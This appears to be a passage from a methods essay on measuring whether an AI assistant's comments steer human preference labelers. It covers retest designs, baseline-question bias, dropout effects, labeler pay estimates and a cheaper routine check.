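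For labels, the greater concern is that a first answer could create a preference. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people believed they were making subliminal choices, but their choices were arbitrary. They later liked the "chosen" options more, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice. A labeler with no view on the job replies might pick the warm one in session 1 and then become attached to it.

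The best evidence on how a baseline question affects an experiment comes from political surveys. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reported that asking the outcome question before the treatment made results more precise with little or no bias. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested this in six experiments with 13,163 American adults. Asking the question twice typically cut the standard error by about half but weakened the measured effects by about 20%. Adding questions between the two measurements didn't reduce this bias.

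Jordan and colleagues recommend accepting this trade-off in most research. It looks worse for choices between two replies, because single labels are noisy. If people divide evenly on a pair and 18% of labels differ on a retest, the correlation between a person's two labels is 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64. Adjusting for the first label then multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.64²) = 0.77. If 32% of labels differ, the multiplier is 0.93, a reduction of only 7%. Losing 20% of the effect would outweigh that reduction, so precision alone wouldn't justify the baseline question.

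This is why ten of the value-laden pairs first appear in session 2. If steering is 24 points on those pairs and 19 on pairs with a baseline question, answering that question probably made people more resistant to the frame. With 53 labelers per group, though, the margin of error for that 5-point difference would be about 7 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 235 people in each framed group.

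### Dropouts, memory and cost

Baltay and colleagues lost a quarter of their students before the end of the second session. With a similar loss, this study would need to recruit 71 people per group to finish with 53. Recruitment can also fall short. Jain and colleagues sought 256 hours of labeling per condition but received 185 on average, because each condition had its own pool of only about 80 active labelers. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* notes that the precision expected from repeated measurement assumes the design doesn't reduce the sample.

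Dropouts after session 2 can distort the estimate of persistence, but not of steering. Suppose 25% of each framed group is missing in session 3 and the rest show 16 points of persistence. With everyone present, the result could have been anywhere from −13 to 37 points. The lower figures are implausible, since the missing people would have to differ by 48 points in the opposite direction to bring the total to zero. With only 5% missing, the range narrows to between 10 and 20 points, so it is worth paying a larger share of the fee for the last session to reduce dropout.

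A week's delay and reshuffled screens make it harder to repeat an answer from memory. People may also remember less than researchers fear. In Jordan and colleagues' surveys, half of the people who gave a different second answer said their view hadn't changed, and only 39% described their change correctly. But the baseline question weakened effects mainly among people who accurately reported whether they had changed, which suggests that some people do remember and try to be consistent. Jordan and colleagues caution that this comparison is inconclusive, because the treatment affected who answered accurately.

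The labelers' pay would be modest, at about $13,000 for 284 people. Each person would work for about 3.3 hours at $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. That time is based on 90 seconds for each preference or clear-quality pair and 4 minutes for each factual item, since Jain and colleagues' labelers checked about 14 sentences an hour. If retest disagreement were 32%, the study would need 1,180 people, and their pay would be about $54,000. These totals exclude platform fees and staff time for writing three versions of every comment.

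### A cheaper version

A team that already uses an AI assistant can collect some of this evidence during routine labeling. The first step requires no extra labels. If the assistant's comments mention a strength of each reply, the software can randomize which strength appears first. With 50,000 labels, this could detect steering of about 1.3 points.

The second step is to repeat some pairs later without the comment. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), for example, people labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to their earlier answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a substantial delay with the two responses in reverse order, and included pairs of identical responses to check attention.

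If 100 labelers each judged 12 repeated pairs, the extra 1,200 labels would take about 30 hours and cost around $420. The team could group the repeated labels by which reply's strength the original comment mentioned first, then compare the groups to detect persistence of about 8 points.

Reversing the left and right replies in a random half of the repeated pairs also exposes position habits. Suppose people pick the left reply regardless of content for 10% of pairs, and 18% of their other labels differ on a retest. Disagreement would be about 16% when the sides stay the same and 26% when they switch. The 10-point difference is the share of pairs that people decided by position. If every repeat were reversed, the study couldn't separate this habit from ordinary inconsistency.

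A handful of repeats is too few to grade individual labelers. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) had one person rate 160 pairs with eight concealed repeats. That person gave exactly the same rating 54% of the time, which the paper treats only as exploratory evidence of their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to inconsistent labelers and treating agreement near 50% on repeated two-way choices as a sign of non-attitudes. With only eight such repeats, about one in seven labelers answering at random would match at least six of their earlier answers, while 4% of labelers whose true consistency is 82% would match four or fewer.

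The cheaper version can't show what the assistant's facts contribute, because every labeler has the assistant. It also can't show whether labelers' tastes have changed in general, because the order of the comments varies from pair to pair. Each labeler therefore sees a mixture of frames, and any general influence tends to cancel out. Persistence on repeated pairs would be ambiguous in the same way as the last column of the hypothetical results.

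Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that full testing is expensive and suggest starting with small sets of repeated items. The strongest argument against the full study is that its results may not last. In Jain and colleagues' study, the benefit of evidence was no longer significant once labelers had more practice, and a new version of the assistant could also change the results. The study is also unnecessary if labelers are only standing in for the designers, who can check directly whether the labels match what they want.

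However, $13,000 to $54,000 is 3% to 11% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract, and the unassisted labels remain usable for training. Assistance may also save enough to pay for the test. Assistance reduced average labeling time by 23% in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, although Schroeder and colleagues' labelers took longer with suggestions than without them.

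Randomizing the order of comments is easy enough to do all the time. The full study is worth running when developers intend the labels to represent what the public wants and the routine check shows steering near the 10-point margin.
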